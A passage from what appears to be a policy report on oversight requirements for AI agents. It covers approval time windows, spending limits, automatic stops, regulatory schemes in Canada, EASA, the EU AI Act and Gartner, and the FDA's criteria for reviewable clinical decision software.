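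Agents that each stay within their own limits can together exceed the company's limit. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000. When a price alert prompted them all to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget that reserved money before each order kept the total within the limit, but at that setting it let through only 14% of the burst traffic. The simulation assumed that the software priced each order's risk correctly, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler regard as the main unsolved problem.

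*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) therefore adds a rolling limit on an agent's total exposure and recommends monitoring exposure across agents that share a model, since they may make the same mistake. If the payment agent's €400,000 limit instead reset at midnight, the agent could pay out €800,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after.

The number of actions also affects how likely a mistake is. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts or money within reach. If each step goes wrong with probability h, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. With one error per 1,000 payments, that is about 4% for 40 payments, 30% for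 360 and 51% for 720. Under this formula, doubling the number of steps never more than doubles the probability, which contradicts the paper's description of the increase as faster than proportional when h is small.

The average daily loss also doesn't show how much the company could lose in a single day. Suppose an agent makes 360 small payments a day, averaging €1,000, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong. The expected loss is €360 a day. If there is instead a one-in-1,000 chance each day that the agent misreads a shared invoice template and gets all 360 payments wrong, the expected loss is the same, but the bad day costs €360,000. The company should record both the expected loss and the loss on a bad day, and base its limits on the loss on a bad day.

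### Is there time for a person to decide?

Human approval gives real control only if a person has enough time to notice the request, read it, decide and put the decision into effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after the agent has already done something irreversible as "notification rather than control".

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposed framework for AI systems that write, defend and test software, compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for review. This leaves out the time before the person sees the request and the time the decision takes to have an effect. Hsu and colleagues measure part of this missing time when an agent hands a task to a person. They measure how long the person takes to acknowledge the handover and how long it is until they are competently in control, and they also track what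 the agent does in the meantime.

Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the window, but if the two are equal, half the decisions will come too late. The time within which 95% of reviews are finished is a safer measure, and the company should include night shifts and busy days when measuring it. The times in these three cases are assumptions.

| | Card payment | Security alert by day | Invoice due in two days |
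|---|---|---|---|
| Decision window | 0.2 seconds | 12 minutes | 48 hours |
| Notice the request | 2 seconds | 2 minutes | 16 hours |
| Read and decide | 7 seconds | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Put the decision into effect | 1 second | 1 minute | 24 hours |
| Total time needed | 10 seconds | 9 minutes | About 40 hours |
| Can a person approve it? | No | Yes, with 3 minutes to spare | Yes, with 8 hours to spare |

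A person would be 50 times too slow to approve the card payment while the customer waits at the till, and no redesign of the screen would make them fast enough. People can instead set the rules in advance and handle disputes afterwards.

In the security case, a server is copying customer files to an unknown address and will finish in 12 minutes. The agent proposes disconnecting it. An analyst who is free can decide in time. If two such alerts arrive together and the analyst handles them in turn, the second decision takes effect after 16 minutes, four minutes too late. At night, the analyst on call may need 15 minutes just to notice the alert. Even during the day, if the server copies files at a steady rate, three-quarters of them will be gone by the ninth minute. The company therefore has to consider how much harm occurs while it waits, even when the case passes the test and a decision can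 still help.

The invoice leaves plenty of time for review, though the clerk must decide before the due date. Suppose the agent asks for approval at 5 pm on Tuesday and the money must arrive by 5 pm on Thursday. The bank may need a full day to deliver the payment, so the clerk has until 5 pm on Wednesday to decide. If the clerk sees the request at 9 am that day, there is enough time to phone the supplier about a changed account number. If the clerk is off sick, someone else has to cover.

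### Four combinations of time and consequence

Arun sorts actions by consequence and reversibility, and requires human authorisation when the consequence is high and the action is hard to reverse. This works only if someone has time to authorise the action. Because the consequence rating already includes reversibility, the company can use the time available as the second dimension.

| | Low consequence | High consequence |
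|---|---|---|
| **Long window** | Correct a typing error in an internal note. The agent can act within limits, and people check samples. | Pay a €200,000 invoice due in two days. A person approves the payment. |
| **Short window** | Decline an €80 card purchase. The agent can act within limits on each action and on the total. | Disconnect a server at two in the morning. Approval would come too late, so the company needs another arrangement. |

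Having time to review an action doesn't mean that someone must review it. A clerk who had to approve every corrected typing error would have less time for the €200,000 invoice. Actions can also move from left to right in the table as their number grows, because wrongly declining 10,000 card purchases is no longer minor.

### When the window is short and the consequence is high

When there is too little time for a person to review an action, requiring their approval would only look like control. They would either answer too late or approve it without reading to meet the deadline.

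The company should first look for a reversible holding action, which can give a person enough time to decide. At night, the analyst needs 22 minutes to respond to the security alert: 15 to notice it, six to read it and decide, and one to carry out the decision. The agent could block the server's outgoing traffic for 30 minutes, which would leave eight minutes to spare, but a 20-minute block would expire before the analyst had finished.

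A holding action needs its own consequence rating because blocking a card, for example, may leave someone unable to pay for medicine. An attacker who learns what triggers a block could also use the agent to shut out the company's customers, so the limits should cover how many cards the agent can block at once.

If no holding action is good enough, an accountable person can allow a narrow class of actions in advance. Ghanem calls this a pre-authorised action envelope. The agent takes these actions at machine speed, and people audit the results. Any other action needs approval first, and if there is no time to get it, the agent can't take the action. The company might let its security agent disconnect any office laptop at night, but not the server that runs supplier payments. People then make the decision weeks earlier, when they have time to think about which machines to include.

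The company can also set a safe default that takes effect if nobody answers. For a suspicious payment, the default can be not to pay. It should work even when the agent has failed, so the payment service itself should reject an unapproved transfer instead of waiting for the agent to cancel it. The company also has to test the default, since a payment run that stops halfway may leave some invoices marked as paid when they are not.

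For some actions, no hold, limit or default is acceptable. An agent responding to a suspected attack might try to delete a backup that appears infected, and a mistake could destroy the last good copy. The company should exclude such actions by removing the agent's permission to take them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not be effective for agents, so a stop button is a poor reason to keep the permission. The drawback of exclusion is that the work then waits for a person or does not get done.

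### When waiting does the harm

Doing nothing is a poor default when the situation is getting worse. Suppose an agent monitors an overloaded power line. The line sags as it heats up, and if it touches a tree, it will shut down and shift its load to neighbouring lines. The line could fail within 90 seconds, but the operator needs three minutes to respond.

The agent can cut power to 2,000 homes for 15 minutes, a loss of 500 home-hours of electricity. If the line fails, 100,000 homes lose power for two hours, a loss of 200,000 home-hours. Assuming the cut always prevents the failure, acting does less harm on average whenever the chance of failure is above 0.25%, or one in 400. The agent could therefore be wrong about most of its alarms and still do less harm than an operator who responds too late.

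However, the calculation treats all homes alike. A 15-minute power cut is a nuisance to most people but could kill someone who depends on a ventilator. The utility should exclude such homes from the permitted cuts beforehand, and it should rate the consequences of cutting and of not cutting separately. In medicine, too, a missed diagnosis can do as much damage as a wrong one. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, want evaluations of diagnostic AI to cover the clinical consequences of false negatives as well as false positives.

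### When higher autonomy is justified

Ghanem argues that higher autonomy is justified when an action is reversible, when an independent check exists and someone has measured it, when a decision is due before a competent review could finish, when there are so many actions to review that reviewers would rubber-stamp them, and when delay helps an attacker. Ghanem believes some tasks already qualify, including sorting security alerts and testing software in isolation.

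Of these conditions, reversibility and an independent check reduce the harm from a wrong action. The other three are reasons to look for an alternative to human approval, because approval would fail or be too burdensome. They do not make the agent more accurate, so the company still has to show that the alternative is safe.

Ghanem's rules also conflict on irreversible actions. The text describes a pre-authorised action as one the organisation can reverse in a tolerable time, but the table of autonomy levels allows bounded autonomy under time pressure if an action is either reversible or independently checkable. A €200,000 transfer could meet the table's condition because software can confirm that the account number matches the contract, even though the invoice might be false. Requiring either both conditions or a firm cap on the total loss is safer for high-consequence actions.

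The company can measure whether a check is independent. Ghanem compares how often a checker misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. If a checking model misses 5% of planted errors but 20% of the agent's own, the ratio is four, which suggests that the two models share blind spots. At 360 payments a day and a 1% error rate, the checker would miss about 16 wrong payments in a month of 22 working days, rather than the four the company would expect from the planted errors.

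The framework is untested. Ghanem reports no new experiment and offers only as a hypothesis that, at high volume, checking samples of a bounded agent's work catches more errors than approving every action. The strongest practical evidence in the paper comes from a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. Ghanem limits the framework to software security. Physical systems, where actions often cannot be reversed, need a separate treatment of consequence according to Ghanem, so the power-line agent would need its own rules.

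The condition about attackers needs care because an attacker can benefit from haste as well as delay. A forged invoice marked "due today" makes the time to decide look short, which may lead the agent to act alone. The company should take the due date from its own order or contract, which the sender cannot change.

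## Setting requirements that match the risk

Once a company has classified an agent's actions and rated their consequences, it can decide how much explanation, traceability, authority and interruption capability each action needs. Several public bodies have written rules that get stricter as the risk grows, but they measure risk differently. Canada's federal government looks at how much a decision affects people, while the EU's aviation regulator looks mainly at how much authority the AI has. The same agent can therefore face much stricter requirements under one scheme than under another.

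### Canada scales by the effect on people

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal institutions, though not private companies. It took effect in April 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. It covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. One such decision is whether to grant a benefit.

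Before deploying such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, algorithm, data, type of decision and impact, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The score places the project at one of four impact levels.

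| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical impact | Little or none, reversible and brief | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The same notice, plus published documentation about the system | As level III |
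| Who decides | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person makes the final decision and can intervene at specific earlier points | As level III |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

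Explanations also become more personal as the impact grows. At the lowest level, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At the higher levels, anyone who is refused a benefit or service must receive an explanation with the decision, including how to challenge the decision where possible.

These duties applied in April 2024. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) then proposed amendments, such as requiring departments to approve their impact assessments as well as complete and publish them. Departments should therefore check each duty against the current directive.

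Under this scheme, a department first works out the impact, which determines how much autonomy it may allow its system. Putting a person in charge does not remove the other duties. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. An agent that only recommends whether to end someone's disability benefit is therefore covered in the same way as one that ends it.

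Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, safeguards do not lower the impact level. If they did, a department could promise a second reviewer, drop to a lower level and then no longer have to keep the reviewer.

The final human decision is the weak point. At level III, an officer who accepts every recommendation in three seconds has still formally made the final decision, just as the payment company's clerk has formally approved each large payment. The training duties help, but the department would still need evidence that officers use their own judgment.

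### Aviation scales by authority, then by safety impact

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published guidance in March 2024 that grades machine-learning systems by how far they can decide and act without approval from their user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. The guidance starts from the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished and adds the user's authority. It also describes the explanation the user needs during operation.

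| AI level | The user's authority | Explanation the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Full; the system helps gather or analyse information | Nothing beyond existing rules for interface design |
| 1B | Full; the system helps the user choose | Enough to judge the suggestion and act on it |
| 2A | Full; the system acts, and the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Feedback on what the system decided or did, without too much to read |
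| 2B | Partial; the system makes some decisions itself, and the user can still intervene in every action | Enough to discuss and negotiate a shared plan |
| 3A | Limited; the user steps in when an alert shows that safety requires it | Enough to decide whether to override the system |
| 3B | None; there is no user | None |

A recommendation-only agent would be at 1B and an approval-dependent agent at 2A, although 2A also includes systems that decide for themselves while the user monitors everything. A bounded autonomous agent could be anywhere from 2B to 3B, depending on how closely a person watches it.

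More autonomy does not always call for more explanation. At 3B, in the last row, no explanation is needed during operation because there is nobody to read it. Engineers and accident investigators still need to understand what happened, so EASA also wants systems to record the data that would explain their behaviour afterwards.

The timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. EASA wants the crew to know before a system lowers the aircraft's landing gear, because this affects the aircraft's performance. In an emergency, the explanation has to be short enough to absorb. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training about how the system works as a form of explainability, which it calls "latent explainability". A pilot with that knowledge can interpret a sudden manoeuvre without reading an explanation.

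If engineers cannot fully explain a model, EASA allows the manufacturer to partly make up for this by adding a monitor that checks the model's output and switches to a conventional backup when something is wrong. The monitor cannot make up for a missing safety or security assessment. The higher the AI level and the more critical the function, the more likely the system is to need such protection.

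EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that safety impact, in addition to authority, is a criterion for adjusting the requirements, as it is for conventional systems. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds how much people rely on the AI. A software tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its output, but it needs qualification if people rely on unchecked output in safety-related work. Reliance is close to effective autonomy, since both depend on what people actually do with the output.

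None of these AI-specific provisions is binding yet. EASA describes the March 2024 paper as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3, and invited comments until 12 August.

### The EU AI Act names the factors but gives no scale

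Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under its third paragraph, oversight measures must be proportionate to "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much.

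Unlike the EASA papers, the Act is law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply yet. An amendment moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 does not specify how to combine risk, autonomy and context. Suppose one agent recommends which job applicants to reject and another rejects them within set limits. The risk and context are similar, but the second agent has more autonomy, so it should have stronger oversight. Article 14 leaves unclear whether that means more explanation, a faster stop control or tighter limits, so two providers could choose different measures and both claim to comply.

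The problem is hardest when no person is present. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of EASA's new draft, describes two forms of oversight for level 3. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful person. According to the essay, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14. Remote oversight plausibly does if the person can respond in time. Delegated oversight is harder to defend because Article 14 requires natural persons to be able to oversee the system while it is in use. A manufacturer would have to show what people still control, such as the oversight system's limits and the decision to take the aircraft out of service.

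### Two schemes written for AI agents

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, presents the framework as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents, so it is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added case studies and new practices for multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias.

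Under the framework, an organisation should first address the risk itself by choosing suitable uses and limiting the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It should then define the significant checkpoints at which a person must approve, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train the agent's users. This order saves the payment company work, because removing the agent's unintended permission to add payees is easier than writing explanation, approval and logging requirements for it.

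Gartner's four levels, which IT-Online reported, are non-binding advice. Level 1 agents only read data and show the result to the person who asked, so Gartner recommends limited data access, user authentication, usage logs and basic tests. For level 2 agents, which give advice, it recommends keeping these controls and adding tests of accuracy and quality, and training in how far to rely on the advice. Level 3 agents act after a person approves each action, and need strong security tests, clear approval steps with an audit trail, and an incident plan. Level 4 agents act alone within limits and need continuous monitoring, enforced limits, rapid rollback, a named owner, and circuit breakers that halt the agent when it crosses a threshold.

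The last three levels correspond closely to recommendation-only, approval-dependent and bounded autonomous agents. But the same agent can face strict requirements under Gartner's scheme and light ones under the Canadian directive, or the reverse. If the department rates the decision to end a disability benefit at level III, the Canadian directive requires it to notify clients, publish documentation, consult an outside expert, train its staff, have its deputy head approve the system and leave the final decision to a person. Under Gartner's scheme, the agent that recommends whether to end the benefit is at level 2 and mainly needs tests and user training. An agent that independently corrects typing errors in internal notes would be at Gartner's level 4, which requires circuit breakers and continuous monitoring, but the Canadian directive would probably not cover it.

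Canada's result makes more sense for the benefit agent, because a wrong recommendation can leave someone without an income. Gartner's controls are useful because they specify what has to replace the person when nobody approves each action. Such controls are less necessary under Canada's directive, which prohibits fully automated decisions at the two highest levels. The consequences of an error are therefore a better guide than autonomy to how strict the requirements should be, though autonomy is more useful for deciding what form they should take.

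### Who needs the information, and when can they still use it?

Each transparency requirement has to give information to someone who can still act on it. A clerk needs an explanation before deciding on a loan, and an applicant who is refused needs one while there is still time to challenge the decision. If applicants have 30 days to appeal and the reasons arrive on day 25, they have five days left to find evidence.

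Auditors and investigators can wait weeks for records, provided the software wrote them when it acted. The payment service needs proof of authority when it receives an instruction, because a record filed the next day cannot block the payment. A stop control is useful to an operator only while harm is still growing or a payment can still be recovered.

The table below applies this reasoning to the three kinds of agent. It is this report's synthesis, and no regulator has adopted or tested it. "Low" and "high" refer to the consequence rating, so an action that does little harm in a single case can still belong in a "high" row if it affects many people or happens many times before anyone notices.

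| Agent and consequence | Explanation | Traceability | Authority record | Interruption capability | If the decision window is short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation-only, low** | A brief reason, with details on request | The recommendation and the data behind it | Which data the agent may read | The person ignores the advice; the owner can switch the agent off | Show the recommendation and one reason |
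| **Recommendation-only, high** | Before the decision, the main reasons, the evidence against and what is missing; afterwards, reasons for the person affected | Also what the agent left out, what the person saw and what they decided | Also who may make the decision and overrule the agent | Also a way to withdraw bad advice and find everyone who relied on it | Train people beforehand; show only facts that could change the decision |
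| **Approval-dependent, low** | What will change and for whom | The proposal, the approval and the result | Who may approve which actions | Refuse approval; undo the action where possible | Let the request expire safely, or move the action within automatic limits |
| **Approval-dependent, high** | The exact action, the reasons, the evidence against and whether anyone can undo it; afterwards, reasons for the person affected | Also what the approver saw and any changes they made | A named approver with authority for that specific action, up to a set amount and date | Also a tested way to halt or recall an action after approval | Use a holding action; if none exists, meet the bounded autonomous requirements or exclude the action |
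| **Bounded autonomous, low** | None before each action; a reason if someone complains or checks a sample | Every action and its result | An owner, limits on each action and on the total, and an expiry date, all checked by software | An automatic stop at a set total or error rate, and a manual stop | Little changes, because nobody approves each action anyway |
| **Bounded autonomous, high** | Before deployment, how the agent behaves and fails, for the person who sets the limits; afterwards, reasons for the people affected | A complete record that the agent cannot alter, matched to the results in other systems | A narrow authorisation from an accountable person, with a short expiry date and conditions that suspend it | An automatic stop tested against a maximum loss, a safe state and trained staff on call | The limits, the stop and the safe state must all work without a person |

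In the second row, the clerk needs evidence against the recommendation because a list of supporting reasons gives them little basis for disagreeing. The record of what the agent left out lets an auditor check how the agent used its selection power.

The fourth row sets the strictest authority-record requirement for actions that a person approves. For a €200,000 payment, the payment service has to establish that the finance manager who clicked "approve" may approve that amount and that the account number has not changed since the approval. For an action with minor consequences, such as emailing a supplier a standard reminder, a list of the people who may approve reminders is enough.

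The last column shortens the explanation, but it also affects whether a manual stop is enough. Suppose the payment agent misreads an invoice template and sends one wrong €1,000 payment every ten seconds. If the operator needs five minutes to respond, the agent will have sent 30 wrong payments, worth €30,000. The company set its maximum loss at €20,000, so a manual stop would be too slow even if the button works. An automatic stop has to take effect by the 20th wrong payment.

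### The four requirements do not rise together

Greater autonomy raises some transparency requirements and lowers others, so a single scale from light to heavy isn't enough. From the first version of the payment agent to the third, the requirements for the authority record and the stop control become stricter, but the explanation before each payment goes from necessary to useless.

Traceability requirements vary less with autonomy than one might expect, because the detail a record needs depends on the consequences of the action or decision. A bounded autonomous agent needs a complete record because nobody watched it act. A recommendation to refuse a mortgage also needs one, since the applicant may challenge the decision and the lender must be able to show what its employee knew.

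The amount of explanation required should not depend on autonomy alone. A person deciding whether to end a disability benefit may need several pages of evidence from a system that advises them, while a far more autonomous agent can pay a €40 electricity bill from a known supplier without explaining it in advance. EASA's levels are partly consistent with this, since the user's need for explanation ends at 3B.

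Consequence comes closer to raising all four together, but it has limits too. A high-consequence action with a 0.2-second window leaves no time for a long explanation. The effort has to go instead into the authorisation and the automatic limits, and into explaining the agent's general behaviour to the person who sets them.

### Would one minimum standard be better?

A uniform standard has advantages. Nobody has to argue about how to classify an agent, auditors can use one checklist, and a company gains nothing by describing an agent as less autonomous than it is. Small organisations may also lack the staff to maintain six sets of requirements.

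Gartner considers uniform governance a cause of failure. According to IT-Online, the firm warns that controls designed for risky agents slow down simple ones and drive employees to build tools outside the rules, while controls designed for simple agents leave autonomous ones underprotected. The article gives no data for this, but a hypothetical example makes the problem plausible. A company might have 50 agents, of which 40 only read harmless documents and ten can change records or move money. If the full requirements take 20 working days per agent and the basic ones take two, applying the full set to every agent takes 1,000 days. Applying the basic set to every agent takes 100 days but leaves the ten risky agents with little protection. Matching the requirements to each agent's risk takes 280 days, or 330 if classifying each agent takes a day.

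The company can also combine the two approaches by setting a minimum for every agent and adding requirements as the consequence or autonomy increases, much as Gartner's level 2 builds on level 1. A sensible minimum would be a named owner, a list of the data and tools the agent may use, a record of what it did, and a way to switch it off. A wrong classification would then weaken the protection without removing it.

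### Companies may understate autonomy

Scaled requirements still give companies a reason to understate an agent's autonomy. A company can avoid the cost of enforced limits by calling its agent approval-dependent, even if the clerk approves everything without reading it. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher AI level when in doubt. This helps when an applicant is honestly unsure, but a company that wants the lower level can claim to have no doubt. An auditor therefore has to check the label against how much autonomy the agent has in practice.

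Splitting a system into parts can also lower its label, for instance when an agent that prepares payments is described as a drafting tool and the one that submits them as a simple connector. EASA prevents this by giving a system the highest level that any of its functions reaches. It also warns against dividing a system too finely, because some small functions run unsupervised by design and would raise the whole system to a level that does not reflect its task. Listing the agents' consequential actions together avoids much of this problem.

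The requirements table also creates an incentive to remove human decision-makers. It requires a detailed explanation before the decision for a high-consequence recommendation, but not for a high-consequence autonomous action. A lender that finds explanations expensive could remove the loan officer and let the agent refuse applications by itself. The lender would have to build limits and an automatic stop, but these might be cheaper than explanations for a large number of applications.

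Two safeguards reduce the temptation. First, the applicant's right to reasons should not depend on whether a person was involved, so automating the decision would not remove the duty to give them. Second, the organisation should decide whether to allow autonomy before it looks up the requirements, as Canada's directive does by requiring a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. Outsiders can also check impact more easily than autonomy. An applicant knows what losing a benefit means but cannot see how long the officer looked at the file.

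Companies can also understate impact. Canadian departments answer their own questionnaires, and a small change in the answers could move a project below a threshold. Publishing the results at least lets affected people and journalists notice when a department rates the loss of a benefit as brief and reversible.

### Transparency cannot justify every delegation

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to delegation itself. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that risks to people increase as people cede more control to an agent. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. A bounded autonomous agent with properly enforced limits doesn't meet that definition, but their argument still applies to the extent that people cede control to it.

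The four requirements cannot settle whether a delegation is acceptable. If an agent wrongly ends 500 people's disability benefits, a perfect log will show exactly how it happened, and each person may receive a clear explanation, but they will still have gone without the money. Even a stop control that works as designed only prevents the agent from wrongly ending more people's benefits.

But less autonomy is not always safer. In the power-line example, waiting for the operator could do far more harm than letting the agent act. EASA's new draft allows for such cases. According to mefby, an AI that makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The manufacturer would then need to provide less evidence, but would first have to prove the safety benefit.

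A company can test a proposed delegation by assuming all four requirements work perfectly and asking whether it would accept the worst result the limits still allow. The payment agent may send up to €400,000 a day, and its automatic stop is supposed to cap the loss at €20,000. If the stop detects only repeated errors, a clever fraud could go unnoticed until it reaches the daily limit. A company that could not survive losing €400,000 should lower the limit, because better explanations or more detailed logs would not recover the money.

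## Explaining a recommendation so that a person can judge it

A person can judge a recommendation only if it includes information that could lead them to reject it. For example, a clerk who is told only "Pay invoice 2217, all checks passed" has no grounds for rejecting the payment.

### What a recommendation has to show

Suppose the payment company receives a €48,000 invoice for 40 pumps from a regular supplier. The invoice matches the order, but the warehouse has received only 36 pumps, and six days ago someone emailed the company asking it to pay into a new bank account. The recommendation-only agent advises the clerk to hold the payment.

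The clerk needs to know which invoice to hold and until when, and needs the facts behind the recommendation, each linked to its source document. The agent should also point out that the delivery note contradicts the invoice and that nobody has confirmed the new account. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that clinical agents should flag gaps and conflicts in the same way. In one scenario, a 72-year-old has chest pain, and the agent lists information missing from the record, such as the patient's cardiac history.

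Uncertainty is harder to express usefully. "92% confident" means little unless someone has checked that advice with this score is right about 92% of the time. A track record is easier to use. Suppose four of the last 50 account changes that the agent flagged were fraudulent. If the clerk pays for the 36 delivered pumps now, the company risks losing €43,200, and its expected loss is 8% of that, or €3,456. Holding the payment incurs a €96 late fee. With only 50 cases, the true fraud rate could be as low as 3%, but holding would still be cheaper on average at any rate above about 0.2%.

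The clerk also needs to see the alternatives, which here are paying in full, paying for 36 pumps, and holding the payment. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz warn that the order and emphasis of reasons can change what people prefer even when the options don't change. Their control system treats taking no action as a full option, not just a fallback for when the agent is unsure. Each alternative should come with its main advantage and drawback, since otherwise the clerk sees a detailed case for one option and no reasons for or against the other two.

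Finally, the agent should state what would change its advice. Here, it should advise paying the €43,200 if the supplier confirms the new account when the clerk calls the number in the original contract. The clerk then knows what to check next, and a sensible hold doesn't become indefinite.

### One recommendation at three depths

The agent could present its advice on the pump invoice in one line, on one screen or as a full file.

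| Depth | What the clerk reads | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One line | Hold invoice 2217. The supplier's bank account changed six days ago and nobody has confirmed it. | The company could easily absorb the loss, for example on a €120 invoice from a supplier it will use only once. |
| One screen | The line above, then: **For paying:** the price matches the order. **Against:** the account change came by email, and the warehouse has 36 of 40 pumps. **Missing:** confirmation from the supplier. **Alternatives:** pay €48,000, or €43,200 for the pumps received. **Would change the advice:** confirmation through the phone number in the contract. | The loss would be noticeable but limited, for example on a single invoice of €4,000. |
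| Full file | The screen above, with links to the invoice, order, delivery note and email; the old and new account numbers side by side; the sender's address next to the one on file; the agent's record on earlier account changes; and the cost of waiting. | The loss would be large or hard to recover, or the error would repeat. |

The pump invoice needs the full file because the amount is large and because a false account number for a regular supplier would also misdirect later payments. Because of that risk to later payments, even a €120 invoice from a regular supplier needs more than one line of explanation if it gives a new account number.

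The one-line version states the most serious doubt first. If it said only that the invoice matched an open order, it would be just as short and still true, but it would steer the clerk towards a mistake. The company's existing consequence rating should determine how much detail the explanation gives. An agent that chose the level of detail itself could underestimate a payment's risk and leave out the details that would reveal the mistake.

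### The FDA's condition of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has detailed guidance on what makes a recommendation reviewable. The guidance is not binding, but it sets out how the agency interprets a 2016 law that excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the January 2026 version as final.

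Software has to meet four criteria to fall outside the definition. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work with medical information, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. Under Criterion 4, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when treating a patient.

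FDA recommends that developers meet Criterion 4 by stating in plain language who the software is for and which patients it covers, what data it uses and how good that data must be, and how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also include relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Developers of proprietary software are not exempt from explaining the basis for its recommendations.

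Two of the agency's examples describe software that ranks approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. They differ mainly in what the doctor can check. The software for cancer drugs meets Criterion 4. It gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The software for depression treatments provides none of these and does not meet the criterion. In a third example, developers trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but a doctor cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables mattered. This software also fails, so a large training set does not make up for leaving a recommendation unexplained.

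### How the FDA treats urgent decisions

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a medical device, even if it comes with a good explanation. The alarm is still allowed, but the agency oversees the product itself instead of relying on a doctor at the bedside to check each alert.

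The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still does not define "time-critical". In one example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary records can escape enforcement, but the same software cannot if it predicts an event within 24 hours. A doctor could read an explanation in far less time than that, so the FDA seems to consider how urgent the condition is as well as how long the review takes.

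### What changed from the 2022 version

Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a consultancy's copy of the 2022 text, makes it possible to compare the two versions directly.

| Matter | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation instead of a list | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but the agency does not intend to enforce the law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
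| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails Criterion 3 | Some scores qualify for the same leniency, such as heart risk calculated from ordinary records |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail Criteria 3 and 4 | No longer part of the general test for Criterion 3; still fail Criterion 4 |
| Presentation | Lists the information to provide | Adds that developers should avoid information overload, put the most relevant facts first and offer further detail |

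Covington says the time-critical limit has moved to Criterion 4, but the 2022 text already applied it there as well, so the practical effect is small. The firm also notes that the agency does not explain how to decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

That gap matters because the agency has dropped a warning from its new discussion of Criterion 3. In 2022, it warned that people are more likely to accept a single answer as correct than to weigh a list of options. The leniency sensibly avoids forcing software to invent alternatives when only one treatment makes sense. But a doctor who sees one answer may still be less inclined to look for another, so the software should at least explain why it ruled out the obvious alternatives.

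The guidance lists AI among the methods that software might use but does not explain how products such as medical chatbots could meet the criteria. FDA (2026) addressed generative AI in a separate discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and asked for public comments. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper rates risk both by what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output.

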